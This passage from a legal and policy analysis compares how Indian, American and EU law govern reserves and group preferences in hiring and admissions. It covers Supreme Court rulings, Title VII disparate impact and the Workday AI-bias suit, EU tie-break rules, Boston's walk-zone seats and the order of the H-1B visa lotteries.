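The treatment of *Chattar Singh* is less satisfying. Datta accepted that ruling for exams whose marks do not count towards the final ranking, and distinguished the Rajasthan test because it supplied 300 of the 400 marks. That difference is real, but a candidate wrongly screened out loses her chance of an open post whether or not the marks count later. The fault the Court found in Rajasthan could therefore recur in any recruitment that begins with a pure screening exam. The Court also left recruiters free to adopt different rules, provided they are constitutional.

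The Supreme Court dismissed the appeal on 19 December 2025. The High Court had to redo its lists, give a fresh typing test to applicants who had missed it, and rework the appointments. If no vacancies remained, appointees with lower marks would have to be replaced, though the Supreme Court asked the High Court to avoid removing serving employees as far as possible. Within weeks, Verdictum reports, two other judges treated the ruling as a precedent, repeating its principle in a dispute over jobs at the Airports Authority of India.

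### Candidates who used a relaxation

None of the Rajasthan applicants had needed a concession. The pass mark in the written test was 150 out of 300 for the general category and lower for the others, and all the applicants had scored well above 150. Three months earlier, the Supreme Court had decided a case that looks much the same, except that it involved applicants who had needed a concession.

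*Union of India & Ors. versus Sajib Roy* (Bagchi, 2025) concerned the recruitment of constables for the central police and border forces. Applicants had to be 18 to 23 years old, but OBC applicants could be up to three years older. Several OBC men who relied on this higher age limit scored below the last OBC candidate selected but above the last person selected for an unreserved post. A high court ordered the government to consider them for the unreserved posts. The Supreme Court reversed that order on 9 September 2025.

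It relied on a 1998 government memorandum, which counts anyone selected under a relaxed standard, for example on age, experience or the number of attempts, against the reserved posts. Such candidates are "deemed as unavailable for consideration against unreserved vacancies". The Court had reached the opposite result in 2010 for police recruitment in Uttar Pradesh, where the state's instructions expressly allowed candidates who had used an age relaxation to take open posts. Bagchi reconciled the two results by leaving the matter to the rules of each recruitment, so a candidate who used a relaxation may win an open post on marks unless those rules forbid it.

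Both versions have some merit. The judges in 2010 reasoned that an age relaxation only lets a candidate sit the exam, and that everyone then faces the same questions. But a general-category man of 25 could not have sat the constables' exam, so letting an OBC man of 25 take an open post applies different conditions to the two. The 2025 ruling does not settle which view is fairer, because the OBC candidates had not challenged the memorandum.

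Bagchi discusses a 2016 ruling on relaxed pass marks in a qualifying test for teachers in Rajasthan. The state had lowered the pass mark for reserved categories but added 20 per cent of everyone's test marks to the final score. A candidate who passed with 53 marks had 10.6 added to her final score, and one with 70 had 14 added. The lower pass mark made the first candidate eligible but did not raise her final score, so she could still win an open post. In *Chaya & Ors. Etc. versus The State of Maharashtra & Anr. Etc* (Aradhe, 2026), another case on teachers' recruitment, the Court again held that such a relaxation does not exclude a candidate from open posts unless the recruitment rules forbid it, according to Legal60's *Reserved Category Candidates Eligible for General Seats on Merit*.

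The software therefore needs each candidate's category, the relaxations she used, and which of those relaxations the employer treats as disqualifying. The check on cutoffs is also less reliable, because in the constables' case the OBC cutoff was above the unreserved one, as it was in Rajasthan, yet the selection was lawful.

### Losing the better job by scoring higher

The rulings so far treat posts as interchangeable. But civil service posts differ, so a candidate from a reserved group who wins an open post can end up with a post they want less than one they could have had through the reserve.

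Suppose the administrative service has one open post and one post reserved for Scheduled Caste candidates, and the information service has one open post. Every candidate prefers the administrative service. The candidates, ranked from best to worst, are general 1, Scheduled Caste 1, general 2 and Scheduled Caste 2.

| Method | Open, administrative | Open, information | Reserved, administrative |
|---|---|---|---|
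| Open posts strictly by rank | General 1 | Scheduled Caste 1 | Scheduled Caste 2 |
| Higher scorer takes the reserved post, next in rank fills the gap | General 1 | General 2 | Scheduled Caste 1 |
| The two Scheduled Caste candidates exchange posts | General 1 | Scheduled Caste 2 | Scheduled Caste 1 |

Under the first method, Scheduled Caste 1 gets a worse job than Scheduled Caste 2, whom she outscored. The second method corrects this but leaves Scheduled Caste 2 without a post, so the group has one post instead of two. The third gives both of them posts, but Scheduled Caste 2 holds an open post although general 2 ranks higher and has none.

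The Court ruled out the first method in *Alok Kumar Pandit* (2012), where it held that a stronger candidate need not accept an inferior post while a weaker member of the same category gets the better one. Datta repeated this as a caveat at the end of the Rajasthan judgment.

The issue came up again in Jharkhand, after the state's sixth combined civil service exam. Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court On Reservation* (2026) reports that Chandan, a Scheduled Caste candidate, scored 611 out of 1,150, won an open place and was sent to the information service. Sanjay Kumar Mahto and Gautam Kumar, from the state's extremely backward classes, scored 621 and 619 and went to the finance service. Candidates from reserved categories with lower marks got the administrative service. The Jharkhand High Court refused to change the allocation in October 2023.

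On 11 August 2026, in *Chandan versus The State of Jharkhand & Ors* (2026), the Supreme Court of India called the law on the main point "quite settled": a candidate who is eligible for a reserved post and has won an open one is entitled to a better reserved post ahead of anyone in the category with lower marks. Two unresolved matters prevented a final order. The other side said that the petitioners had used a relaxation, but the judges had not yet seen evidence of this. The judges also still had to consider what happens to unreserved candidates when someone leaves an open post for a reserved one, which is the choice between the last two rows of the table.

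The dispute appears to have ended on 1 December 2026, when the Supreme Court ordered a new merit list for the same exam within 90 days (The Avenue Mail, *Supreme Court orders fresh JPSC merit list within 90 days*, 2026). The Hindi newspaper Deshbandhu (2026) adds that the state must appoint the candidates who qualify under the revised list. Some serving officers who lose their place on it may have done nothing except accept the jobs the commission offered. All such officers can stay for three months, after which the state government will decide what happens to them.

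### Who may use the reserve for the poor

*Janhit Abhiyan* (2022) was about whom Parliament may leave out of a reserve, whereas the earlier cases were about how to fill the places. A constitutional amendment of 2019 allowed a new vertical reservation of up to ten per cent for "economically weaker sections". This reservation excludes the Scheduled Castes, the Scheduled Tribes and the backward classes that already had reserves, so a poor Scheduled Caste family cannot use it.

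The Supreme Court upheld the amendment by three votes to two. The majority held that Parliament may treat poor people outside the existing reserves as a class of their own. It reasoned that also admitting people covered by the existing reserves to the new one would give them a double advantage and defeat its purpose.

Justice Bhat dissented, joined by Chief Justice U.U. Lalit. They accepted that the State may help people because they are poor. They objected that most of India's poor belong to the excluded groups, and that only caste or tribe kept a poor member of those groups out. They saw the older reserves as compensation for exclusion and stigma. Bhat did not think that access to those reserves made anyone less poor, or that it was a privilege for which a person should give up help meant for the poor.

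The majority's argument resembles the one that failed in Rajasthan, but it is stronger because a poor Scheduled Caste applicant would have qualified for two reserves, whereas the Rajasthan applicants were not using any.

The exclusion also makes the computation simpler. Because nobody can belong to two vertical categories, an authority can fill the places reserved for those categories in any order once it has filled the open places. If the dissenters had won and Parliament had then opened the reserve to all poor people, someone would have had to decide whether a poor Scheduled Caste applicant takes a place reserved for the poor or one reserved for the Scheduled Castes. If she took a place reserved for the poor, the Scheduled Caste place could go to another member of the Scheduled Castes, who might otherwise get nothing.

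## American and European limits on using group membership

Indian court cases are mostly about how to compute reserves that the law allows. In the United States and the European Union, a program that set aside jobs by race or sex would usually be unlawful, so disputes there are about what an employer or school may do instead. Organisations in both places are often allowed to record protected traits, such as race and sex, to check for discrimination, but the laws are much stricter about letting those traits affect who is selected.

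### The American ban on adjusted scores

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added a rule about tests in 1991. State employment offices had been reporting aptitude test scores as percentiles within each applicant's racial group, a practice called race norming. If a raw score of 60 was higher than the scores of 70 per cent of Black test-takers but only 50 per cent of white ones, employers saw a 70 for a Black applicant with that score and a 50 for a white one.

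The amendment, printed in the U.S. Code (2011), prohibits employers from adjusting test scores, using different cutoffs, or otherwise altering test results based on group membership. A hiring program therefore may not use race or sex when it computes a test score or compares it with a pass mark.

A reserve does neither of these things directly. A program could rank everyone by the same score, fill the open places, and then give the reserved places to the highest-scoring remaining women. But the last woman selected might well score lower than the highest-ranked man rejected. Whether this counts as a different cutoff depends on what "cutoff" means, a question India's Supreme Court also had to decide in 2011.

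The Wisconsin Attorney General (1992) issued an opinion on "expanded certification", which adds members of certain groups to the list of candidates for a job. The Attorney General found no unambiguous intention in Congress to prohibit this, and cited Senator Edward Kennedy, who had described a cutoff as the minimum passing score a person needs to be considered.

That reading would not make a reserve lawful, because a reserve uses the trait to decide who gets the job, while expanded certification only lengthens a list. Another clause from 1991 makes it unlawful, with some exceptions, for a protected trait to be even one motivating factor in an employment decision.

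The Supreme Court was more permissive before these amendments. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it let a California agency promote Diane Joyce, who scored 73 in her interview, over Paul Johnson, who scored 75. The agency had a voluntary plan for jobs that very few women held. The Court has not overruled that decision, but the current Justice Department doubts that its reasoning has survived.

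### When avoiding disparate impact becomes disparate treatment

An employer who ignores group membership can still break Title VII. The power company in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) required a high school diploma and passing test scores for certain jobs. The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company because the requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately and were not significantly related to doing the jobs well.

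Congress wrote this disparate-impact test into the statute in 1991. A claim that reaches trial has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

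An employer can estimate its risk at the first step by comparing groups' selection rates. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. New Haven, Connecticut, had such a disparity in 2003, when it held exams to choose fire lieutenants and captains.

| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed |
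|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

The Black pass rate was 54 per cent of the white rate on the lieutenants' exam and 59 per cent on the captains'. No Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued for disparate treatment.

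They won by five votes to four in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The city had discarded the results because of the candidates' race, which required a legal justification. The U.S. Supreme Court (2009) held that an employer may do this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Unequal pass rates were not enough, because they establish only the first of the three steps. New Haven would also have needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, quotes the majority's statement that "fear of litigation alone" cannot justify relying on race against people who passed.

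The Court also considered the less drastic option of reweighting the exams. New Haven had counted the written exam for 60 per cent and the oral exam for 40 per cent, and a different split might have let Black candidates qualify for promotion. The majority said that changing the formula after the exams could well have violated the 1991 ban on altering results. A program that recalculates scores until the groups' selection rates match would have the same problem, even if it applies the new formula to everyone.

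The timing matters because the majority allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. An employer could probably compare two proposed exams for their likely effect on different groups and choose the better one. Once candidates have taken an exam and expect promotions from it, acting on the same comparison can deny identifiable people the promotions they expect.

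In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the U.S. Supreme Court also gave employers some protection against disparate-impact suits. New Haven could defend a later suit by pointing to strong evidence that discarding the results would have been disparate treatment. Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter, soon tested this defense by challenging the 60/40 weighting. In 2011, a federal appeals court let his case continue because he had not been a party to *Ricci*, so the protection was weaker in practice than it looked.

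### The same protection for majorities

Two later rulings leave even less room for group preferences. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina could not give applicants an advantage because of their race. The majority reasoned that places are limited, so giving some applicants an advantage disadvantages others. It also objected that the programmes had no measurable goals and no end date.

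Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, if they connect it to her character or abilities. A program could credit an essay about organising a community after a racist attack, but it could not infer the writer's race from the essay and add points for race.

In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, lost a promotion to a lesbian and was then demoted and replaced by a gay man. Some lower courts had required majority-group plaintiffs to offer extra evidence that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement. It did not decide whether Ames had suffered discrimination, and its ruling covered only disparate treatment. The Justice Department argues that the same reasoning should apply to disparate impact. If it did, employers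 would have to check whether their software disadvantages men or white applicants as well.

### Federal enforcement after April 2025

The Trump administration regards disparate-impact liability itself as a source of discrimination. In April 2025 it issued an executive order rejecting such liability, numbered 14281 according to the law firm Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026). The order directed agencies to stop relying on disparate impact when enforcing anti-discrimination law, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

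The administration's fullest legal argument is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. The Office addressed the opinion, dated 9 June, to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The opinion treats *Ricci* as proof that disparate-impact law pushes employers towards decisions based on race. Even an employer who only wants to know whether it has a disparate-impact problem must first sort its applicants by race.

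The Office would keep disparate impact only to detect likely intentional discrimination. On its reading, tests and similar requirements are presumed to be job-related, and an employer needs only a rational business purpose. Applicants must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity and that an alternative would work as well and cost no more.

The concern about incentives is reasonable, and the Supreme Court has shared it. But the proposed remedy fits poorly with the 1991 amendments. Congress passed them partly to reverse *Wards Cove*, a 1989 decision that made applicants prove that a practice had no business justification. A presumption that tests are job-related would return much of that burden to applicants. The Office also relies on *Wards Cove* for its strict view of alternatives, although Congress required courts to apply that concept under the law as it stood on 4 June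 1989, the day before the decision.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. An employer can check this without a racial target, for example by testing whether high scorers perform better. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much evidence an employer should need to keep a test that excludes one group more than another.

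Agencies acted quickly after the opinion. In July 2026, the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, and the Education Department removed disparate impact from its rules on race discrimination in schools, effective immediately. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal personnel office dropped the 1978 testing guidelines from its rules on 31 July. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. On 28 October, the EEOC rescinded its guidance on when employers may reject people for a criminal record.

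The EEOC plans to withdraw the 1978 guidelines too. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a final rule planned for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. By October, the proposal was under White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Outsiders may also find it harder to detect disparities. The EEOC voted 2–1 in July to propose ending an annual report on race and sex that it has required from larger employers since 1966 (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

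### What applicants and states can still do

None of these steps repeals the statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says that the Office's opinion binds only the EEOC and that a judge may reject it. Applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws. The National Law Review points out that an employer may be worse off without the 1978 guidelines, because it would still have to defend its tests but would lose the standard method for doing so.

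Several states are moving in the opposite direction. Colorado will require employers to file workforce data with the state from July 2027, even if the federal report ends, according to Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*. A Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. New York City's law on automated hiring tools sets penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

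The most important private case about screening software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Workday sells recruitment software and did not itself reject Mobley, but in 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent.

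In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective action for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026, she refused to dismiss claims under California law. According to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, she did so because Workday has its headquarters in the state. The plaintiffs then asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination.

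Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. The plaintiffs challenge three features, one that compares a résumé with a job posting, one that measures how well an application matches the job, and one that finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday replies that two companies built them on different data and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the members of the collective.

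These objections bear on the first step of the disparate-impact test, which requires plaintiffs to identify a particular practice. One analysis could cover all the applicants if 500 employers used the same scoring model with the same settings, but the plaintiffs might have to prove 500 separate practices if each employer had its own settings. Lin has scheduled a hearing for 9 March 2027, and no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

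The Justice Department's opinion should matter little for the age claims because it explicitly excludes age discrimination. The 1991 ban on adjusting scores does not list age either. Software can therefore face different rules for race and age even when it uses one score for both.

### Neighbourhood and income as substitutes

Some school districts that stopped using race now reserve seats by neighbourhood. Chicago's selective public high schools made this change after a federal court stopped supervising their desegregation in 2009. The district sorts census tracts into four tiers by characteristics such as income, adults' education levels, home ownership and the share of single-parent families. Each tier contains roughly a quarter of the city's school-age children.

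Under the formula that Chicago adopted for 2012, a school fills 30 per cent of its seats by citywide rank and then gives each tier 17.5 per cent. At a school with 200 seats, the top 60 applicants get in regardless of address, followed by the top 35 remaining applicants from each tier. The tiers are therefore over-and-above reserves, and the formula does not use race at any step.

Using place instead of race to increase racial diversity can lower entrance scores more than necessary. The economists Glenn Ellison and Parag Pathak estimated in 2021 that Chicago could have avoided about three-quarters of the drop in entrance scores at its top two schools by considering race directly. They also found that the tiers admitted fewer low-income students than racial quotas would have. A family's income can differ greatly from its tract's average, so a well-off family in a poor tract can use the reserve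 while a poor family in a rich tract cannot.

Boston and Fairfax County, Virginia, defended similar policies in court. For 2021, Boston filled 20 per cent of the seats at its three exam schools by citywide grades and divided the rest among postcode areas in proportion to their numbers of school-age children. It filled those seats in rounds, starting with the area that had the lowest median income. White and Asian American students' combined share of offers fell from about 61 to 49 per cent.

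Thomas Jefferson High School in Fairfax County dropped its entrance exam in 2020. It guaranteed places to the best-qualified applicants from each public middle school, up to 1.5 per cent of that middle school's eighth-grade class, and gave extra credit for circumstances such as poverty. Evaluators did not know applicants' names or race. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73 to 54 per cent.

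Parents' groups sued in both places and lost on appeal in 2023. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case in 2024, which does not mean it endorsed the rulings. Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas dissented both times.

Defenders of these policies call them neutral because the same criteria apply to every child. A poor white student gains as much from living in a poor area as a poor Black student does. Governments also have non-racial reasons to spread opportunities across neighbourhoods. The Constitution permits a neutral law with unequal effects unless the government adopted it because of those effects.

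Opponents call the criteria proxies for race. If a school board picks a formula to reduce the number of Asian American students, hiding names from the evaluators does not change that purpose. The Office of Legal Counsel takes this view of employment, arguing that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It cites *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision on voting districts in which the Supreme Court applied its strictest test because race had played a role.

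The two sides also measure harm differently. In the Thomas Jefferson case, the appeals court compared groups' success rates under the new policy and found that Asian Americans were still doing better than average, with about 49 per cent of applications and 54 per cent of offers. Alito compared the results with those under the old policy. He objected that the court's method would let a school deliberately discriminate against a successful group until that group lost its advantage. His objection is strong where someone proves a racial purpose. But if courts used his comparison as a general test, they would be treating whatever policy came first as fair.

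A court cannot decide such a case from the computer code alone. Two districts could run identical programs, one to help poor neighbourhoods and the other to reduce the number of students from a particular race, and only the second would be acting unlawfully. Board minutes and messages, and any simulations of the racial results, would be better evidence of a district's purpose than the program.

### The European tie-break

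EU law allows some preferences for the underrepresented sex at work, but not a simple reserve of jobs. The Court of Justice of the European Union set the limits in four cases.

In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected a law in Bremen, Germany, that automatically preferred a woman to an equally qualified man wherever women held fewer than half the posts. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule from another German state because an exception allowed the employer to choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Badeck* (2000), it accepted a more elaborate scheme from the state of Hesse. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that required a university to choose a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man unless the difference in their qualifications was very large.

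Together, the rulings give an employer roughly this procedure when a man and a woman compete for one post:

1. Check whether women are underrepresented in posts of that kind. If not, sex plays no part.
2. Compare the candidates' merits by objective criteria that do not themselves disadvantage women.
3. If one candidate is clearly better qualified, choose that person.
4. If their merits are equal or nearly equal, examine each candidate's individual circumstances.
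5. If those circumstances favour the man, choose him. Otherwise, choose the woman.

Step 3 is hard to program because the preference applies only to ties, and a strict ranking has none. If the programmer instead treats scores within two marks of each other as equal, a woman beats a man whenever her score is no more than two marks below his. Giving every woman two extra marks and resolving ties in favor of women would have the same effect. The two-mark rule complies with *Abrahamsson* only if two marks really make no difference to how qualified someone is.

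A program could handle part of step 4. In Hesse, the overriding reasons included severe disability, long-term unemployment and earlier part-time work for family reasons, and an application form could record all of these. But the Court requires an assessment that considers each candidate's particular situation, and a fixed list cannot cover every relevant fact. If a program applied only the listed exceptions and otherwise always chose the woman, a man with an unlisted reason would face the automatic preference that the Court rejected in *Kalanke*.

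EU data protection law is another obstacle because it generally gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, but they require safeguards such as human review. Software could find the near-ties and collect the evidence, while a person with real authority to disagree makes the decision.

The Court allows firmer numerical rules at earlier stages of selection. In *Badeck*, it accepted rules that gave qualified women at least half of the interview places and half of certain training places in fields where they were underrepresented. These rules gave women more opportunity to compete but did not guarantee them a job. An employer could automate much of the work of drawing up such a shortlist.

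### Company boards and the 2026 deadline

A 2022 EU directive applies the tie-break to the boards of large listed companies. It set 30 June 2026 as the deadline for the underrepresented sex to hold 40 per cent of non-executive directorships, or 33 per cent of all directorships. Companies with fewer than 250 employees are exempt.

Under the directive, the required number of non-executive directors from the underrepresented sex is the number closest to 40 per cent of the total that does not exceed 49 per cent. A board with nine non-executive directors therefore needs four from the underrepresented sex. A board with four needs only one, because two would be 50 per cent.

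A company that misses the target must set clear, neutral criteria in advance, compare the candidates individually and prefer the underrepresented sex when candidates are equally qualified, unless weightier legal reasons favor the other candidate. It does not have to give the next seat to a woman. An unsuccessful candidate can ask for the criteria and the comparison. If she shows facts suggesting that she was equally qualified, the company has to prove that it followed the rule. Countries that already had effective measures may suspend these procedures.

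### Using sensitive data to correct bias

An organisation cannot easily check its software for racial bias without knowing people's race, but EU data protection law generally prohibits processing data on race, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other sensitive traits. The prohibition does not cover sex or age, so testing for bias on those grounds is easier.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, made a narrow exception for high-risk systems, which include most recruitment software. Providers may process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, delete it once the bias is corrected, and record why it was necessary. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission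 to other AI systems and to the organisations that deploy them, so its current scope may differ from the 2024 wording.

The exception covers only how a provider may use data. A developer could use applicants' ethnicity to discover that a model underrates people from one group, and then retrain the model. The exception would not by itself make it lawful for an employer to prefer applicants from that group, for example by adding five points to each of their scores. American employers need no comparable permission to compute selection rates by race, but *Ricci* limits how they may act on the results.

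### One reserve under three legal orders

The earlier example with four posts shows how much the legal system matters. A public employer ranks seven applicants by exam as g1, r1, g2, g3, r2, r3, r4, and reserves two of the four posts for group R. Suppose R consists of women, the other three applicants are men, and all seven belong to India's general category.

| Legal order | Selected |
|---|---|
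| India, minimum guarantee of two women | g1, r1, g2, r2 |
| United States, Title VII | g1, r1, g2, g3 |
| EU, g3 clearly better qualified than r2 | g1, r1, g2, g3 |
| EU, g3 and r2 equally qualified, women underrepresented, nothing specific favouring g3 | g1, r1, g2, r2 |

If R were a Scheduled Caste instead, India would apply the reserve over and above the open places and select g1, r1, r2 and r3. An American employer could not lawfully use a racial reserve of this kind, and the EU's rulings on sex discrimination suggest that a fixed ethnic reserve would be unlawful there too.

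The American employer could face a discrimination suit even though it followed the ranking. It selected all three men but only one of the four women. If the selection rates were the same among 700 applicants, women could easily show a disparate impact, and the employer would have to defend the exam as job-related. It could not avoid that suit by replacing g3 with r2 after seeing the scores.

The rules for disability are different. American disability law does not allow people without disabilities to bring a claim that an employer favoured disabled applicants, and EU law gives governments considerable freedom to promote disabled people's employment. Germany, for example, requires employers with at least 20 jobs to fill five per cent of them with severely disabled people or pay a levy. If R consisted of disabled people, an employer in any of the three legal systems might lawfully select g1,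 r1, g2 and r2.

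## Records from Boston schools and the US visa lottery

Boston's public schools and the US H-1B work visa both had reserves of publicly known size. Much of their effect depended on the processing order, which hardly anyone outside the agencies discussed for years. Researchers have since used application data to estimate what difference the order made.

### Half the seats for the neighbourhood

Boston stopped using race and ethnicity to place children in schools in 1999. Many people wanted the city to return to neighbourhood schools, while others wanted to keep school choice. The school committee kept choice, but gave children from a school's "walk zone", the area around it, priority for half of its seats and opened the other half to everyone. According to Dur and colleagues, the superintendent hoped the plan would satisfy both sides.

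Walk-zone children's share of the places at popular schools stayed at around 50 per cent, although one would expect them to fill the half reserved for them and win some of the open seats as well. This happened because the software filled the walk-zone seats first.

Dur and colleagues explain the effect with a school that has 100 seats, 50 of them reserved for children from the walk zone. It has 100 applicants from the walk zone and 100 from elsewhere. A lottery ranks them, and the best 100 numbers go to 50 children from each group. If the school fills the reserved seats first, the 50 walk-zone children with the best numbers take them. The other 50 walk-zone children all have numbers outside the top 100, so they lose every open seat to children from elsewhere. The school admits 50 children from each group, the same as with no reserve. If the school fills the open seats first, about 25 children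 from each group get them. Another 50 walk-zone children then take the reserved seats, so the school admits about 75 walk-zone children in total.

### Rerunning four years of applications

Dur and colleagues obtained the preference lists and lottery numbers of nearly 25,000 applicants from 2009 to 2012 and reran the assignment under other rules. The table shows the percentage of applicants who get a school in their walk zone.

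| Rule | First kindergarten year | Second kindergarten year | Grade 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No walk-zone seats | 46.2 | 47.2 | 39.1 |
| Half the seats, filled first | 46.6 | 47.6 | 39.6 |
| Boston's actual system | 47.2 | 48.5 | 39.7 |
| Half the seats, filled last | 54.8 | 54.5 | 43.2 |
| Walk-zone priority for every seat | 57.4 | 56.5 | 44.5 |

Boston's system produced almost the same assignments as it would have with no reserve. In the first kindergarten year, removing the reserve would have changed the assignments of only 3 per cent of children. Giving walk-zone priority for every seat would have changed 19 per cent, so the reserve's small effect was not due to families wanting nearby schools anyway. Dur and colleagues repeated the comparison with 500 other lottery draws and found similar averages.

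Reversing the order while keeping the half-and-half split would have placed 691 more of these kindergarten children in their walk zones. Going from no walk-zone seats to walk-zone priority for every seat would have placed 938 more. Reversing the order would therefore have had about three-quarters of the effect of the largest possible change in the reserve's size. Dur and colleagues also found that, if the open seats came first, a reserve of only about 5 to 10 per cent of the seats would match Boston's results.

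Neither order would have produced a result halfway between the two sides' positions. Filling the walk-zone seats first moved the results for the first kindergarten year 3 per cent of the way from no priority to full priority, and filling them last would have moved them 77 per cent. The city could have got near the middle by filling the open seats first and reserving fewer than half the seats, or by reserving more than half and continuing to fill the walk-zone seats first.

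The reruns hold each family's submitted ranking fixed. This is reasonable because Boston used deferred acceptance, under which families cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, though some may have done so anyway. The reruns cannot show whether a stronger walk-zone priority would have led families to move house or leave the public schools.

### What a second lottery would have done

Filling the walk-zone seats first hurt walk-zone children in two ways. The children who missed those seats had poor lottery numbers, which Dur and colleagues call random number bias. Fewer walk-zone children were also left to compete for the open seats, which they call processing bias.

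A separate lottery for the open seats removes only the first problem. In the example with 100 seats, the 50 remaining walk-zone children would have the same chance as the 100 children from elsewhere and would win about 17 of the 50 open seats. That would bring the walk-zone total to about 67, still below 75, because the 50 children who took reserved seats are no longer competing.

In the Boston data, the separate lottery helped much less than in the example. It raised the number of walk-zone placements in the first kindergarten year from 3,879 to 4,034, while reversing the order raised it to 4,570. It also left a few more children without any school, 2,082 instead of 2,055.

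### Why Boston dropped the policy

In 2012, Mayor Thomas Menino called for the city to send children to schools closer to home. A year of debate followed, with more than 70 public meetings. Supporters of neighbourhood schools were upset to learn from the researchers' findings that the reserve had done so little. Supporters of school choice wanted the city either to keep filling the walk-zone seats first or to abolish the reserve.

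In March 2013, Superintendent Carol Johnson proposed abolishing the walk-zone priority. She argued that it had not worked as intended and that a new system would limit families to schools fairly close to home anyway. The change took effect for the 2013–14 school year, so Boston never tried filling the open seats first.

The economist Alex Rees-Jones, who later studied visas with two of the Boston researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that people in 1999 apparently did not realise they had to agree on the order of the seats as well as their number.

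### Four procedures for the same visas

The H-1B visa lets American employers temporarily hire foreign workers for jobs that require specialised knowledge. Congress allows 65,000 new workers a year under the general limit. The H-1B Visa Reform Act of 2004 added 20,000 visas for people with a master's or higher degree from an American university. Jobs at universities and some research organisations do not count towards these limits. Congress did not specify how to fill the two sets of visas, so U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency in charge, had to decide. Pathak and colleagues identified four procedures that it has used.

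| Fiscal years | Filled first | Ranking | What prompted the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Open visas | Date of arrival | The Act took effect after the open visas had gone |
| 2006–2008 | Reserved visas | Date of arrival | The agency's reading of the Act |
| 2009–2019 | Reserved visas | Two lotteries | A rush of petitions on the first day |
| From 2020 | Open visas | Two lotteries | A presidential order to favour skilled workers |

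The Act came into force in March 2005, partway through the fiscal year. USCIS had already allocated the 65,000 open visas and could not tell which recipients had American advanced degrees, so it added the 20,000 reserved visas afterwards. From the next year, it followed its own interpretation of the Act, under which the first 20,000 people with advanced degrees did not count towards the 65,000. It therefore filled the reserved visas first.

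Both procedures ranked petitions by the day they arrived. Employers paid for overnight delivery so their petitions would arrive early, and in April 2007 more than 150,000 petitions for fiscal year 2008 arrived on one day. USCIS responded in March 2008 by giving employers five days to apply and choosing petitions by lottery. It held one lottery for the open visas and another for the reserved visas, limited to people with advanced degrees.

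The last change was deliberate. In 2017 President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), of which USCIS is part, to propose ways to direct the visas to the most skilled or best-paid workers. USCIS decided to fill the open visas first, and predicted that this would select up to 5,340 more people with advanced degrees each year, an increase of 16 per cent.

### Three results from one pool

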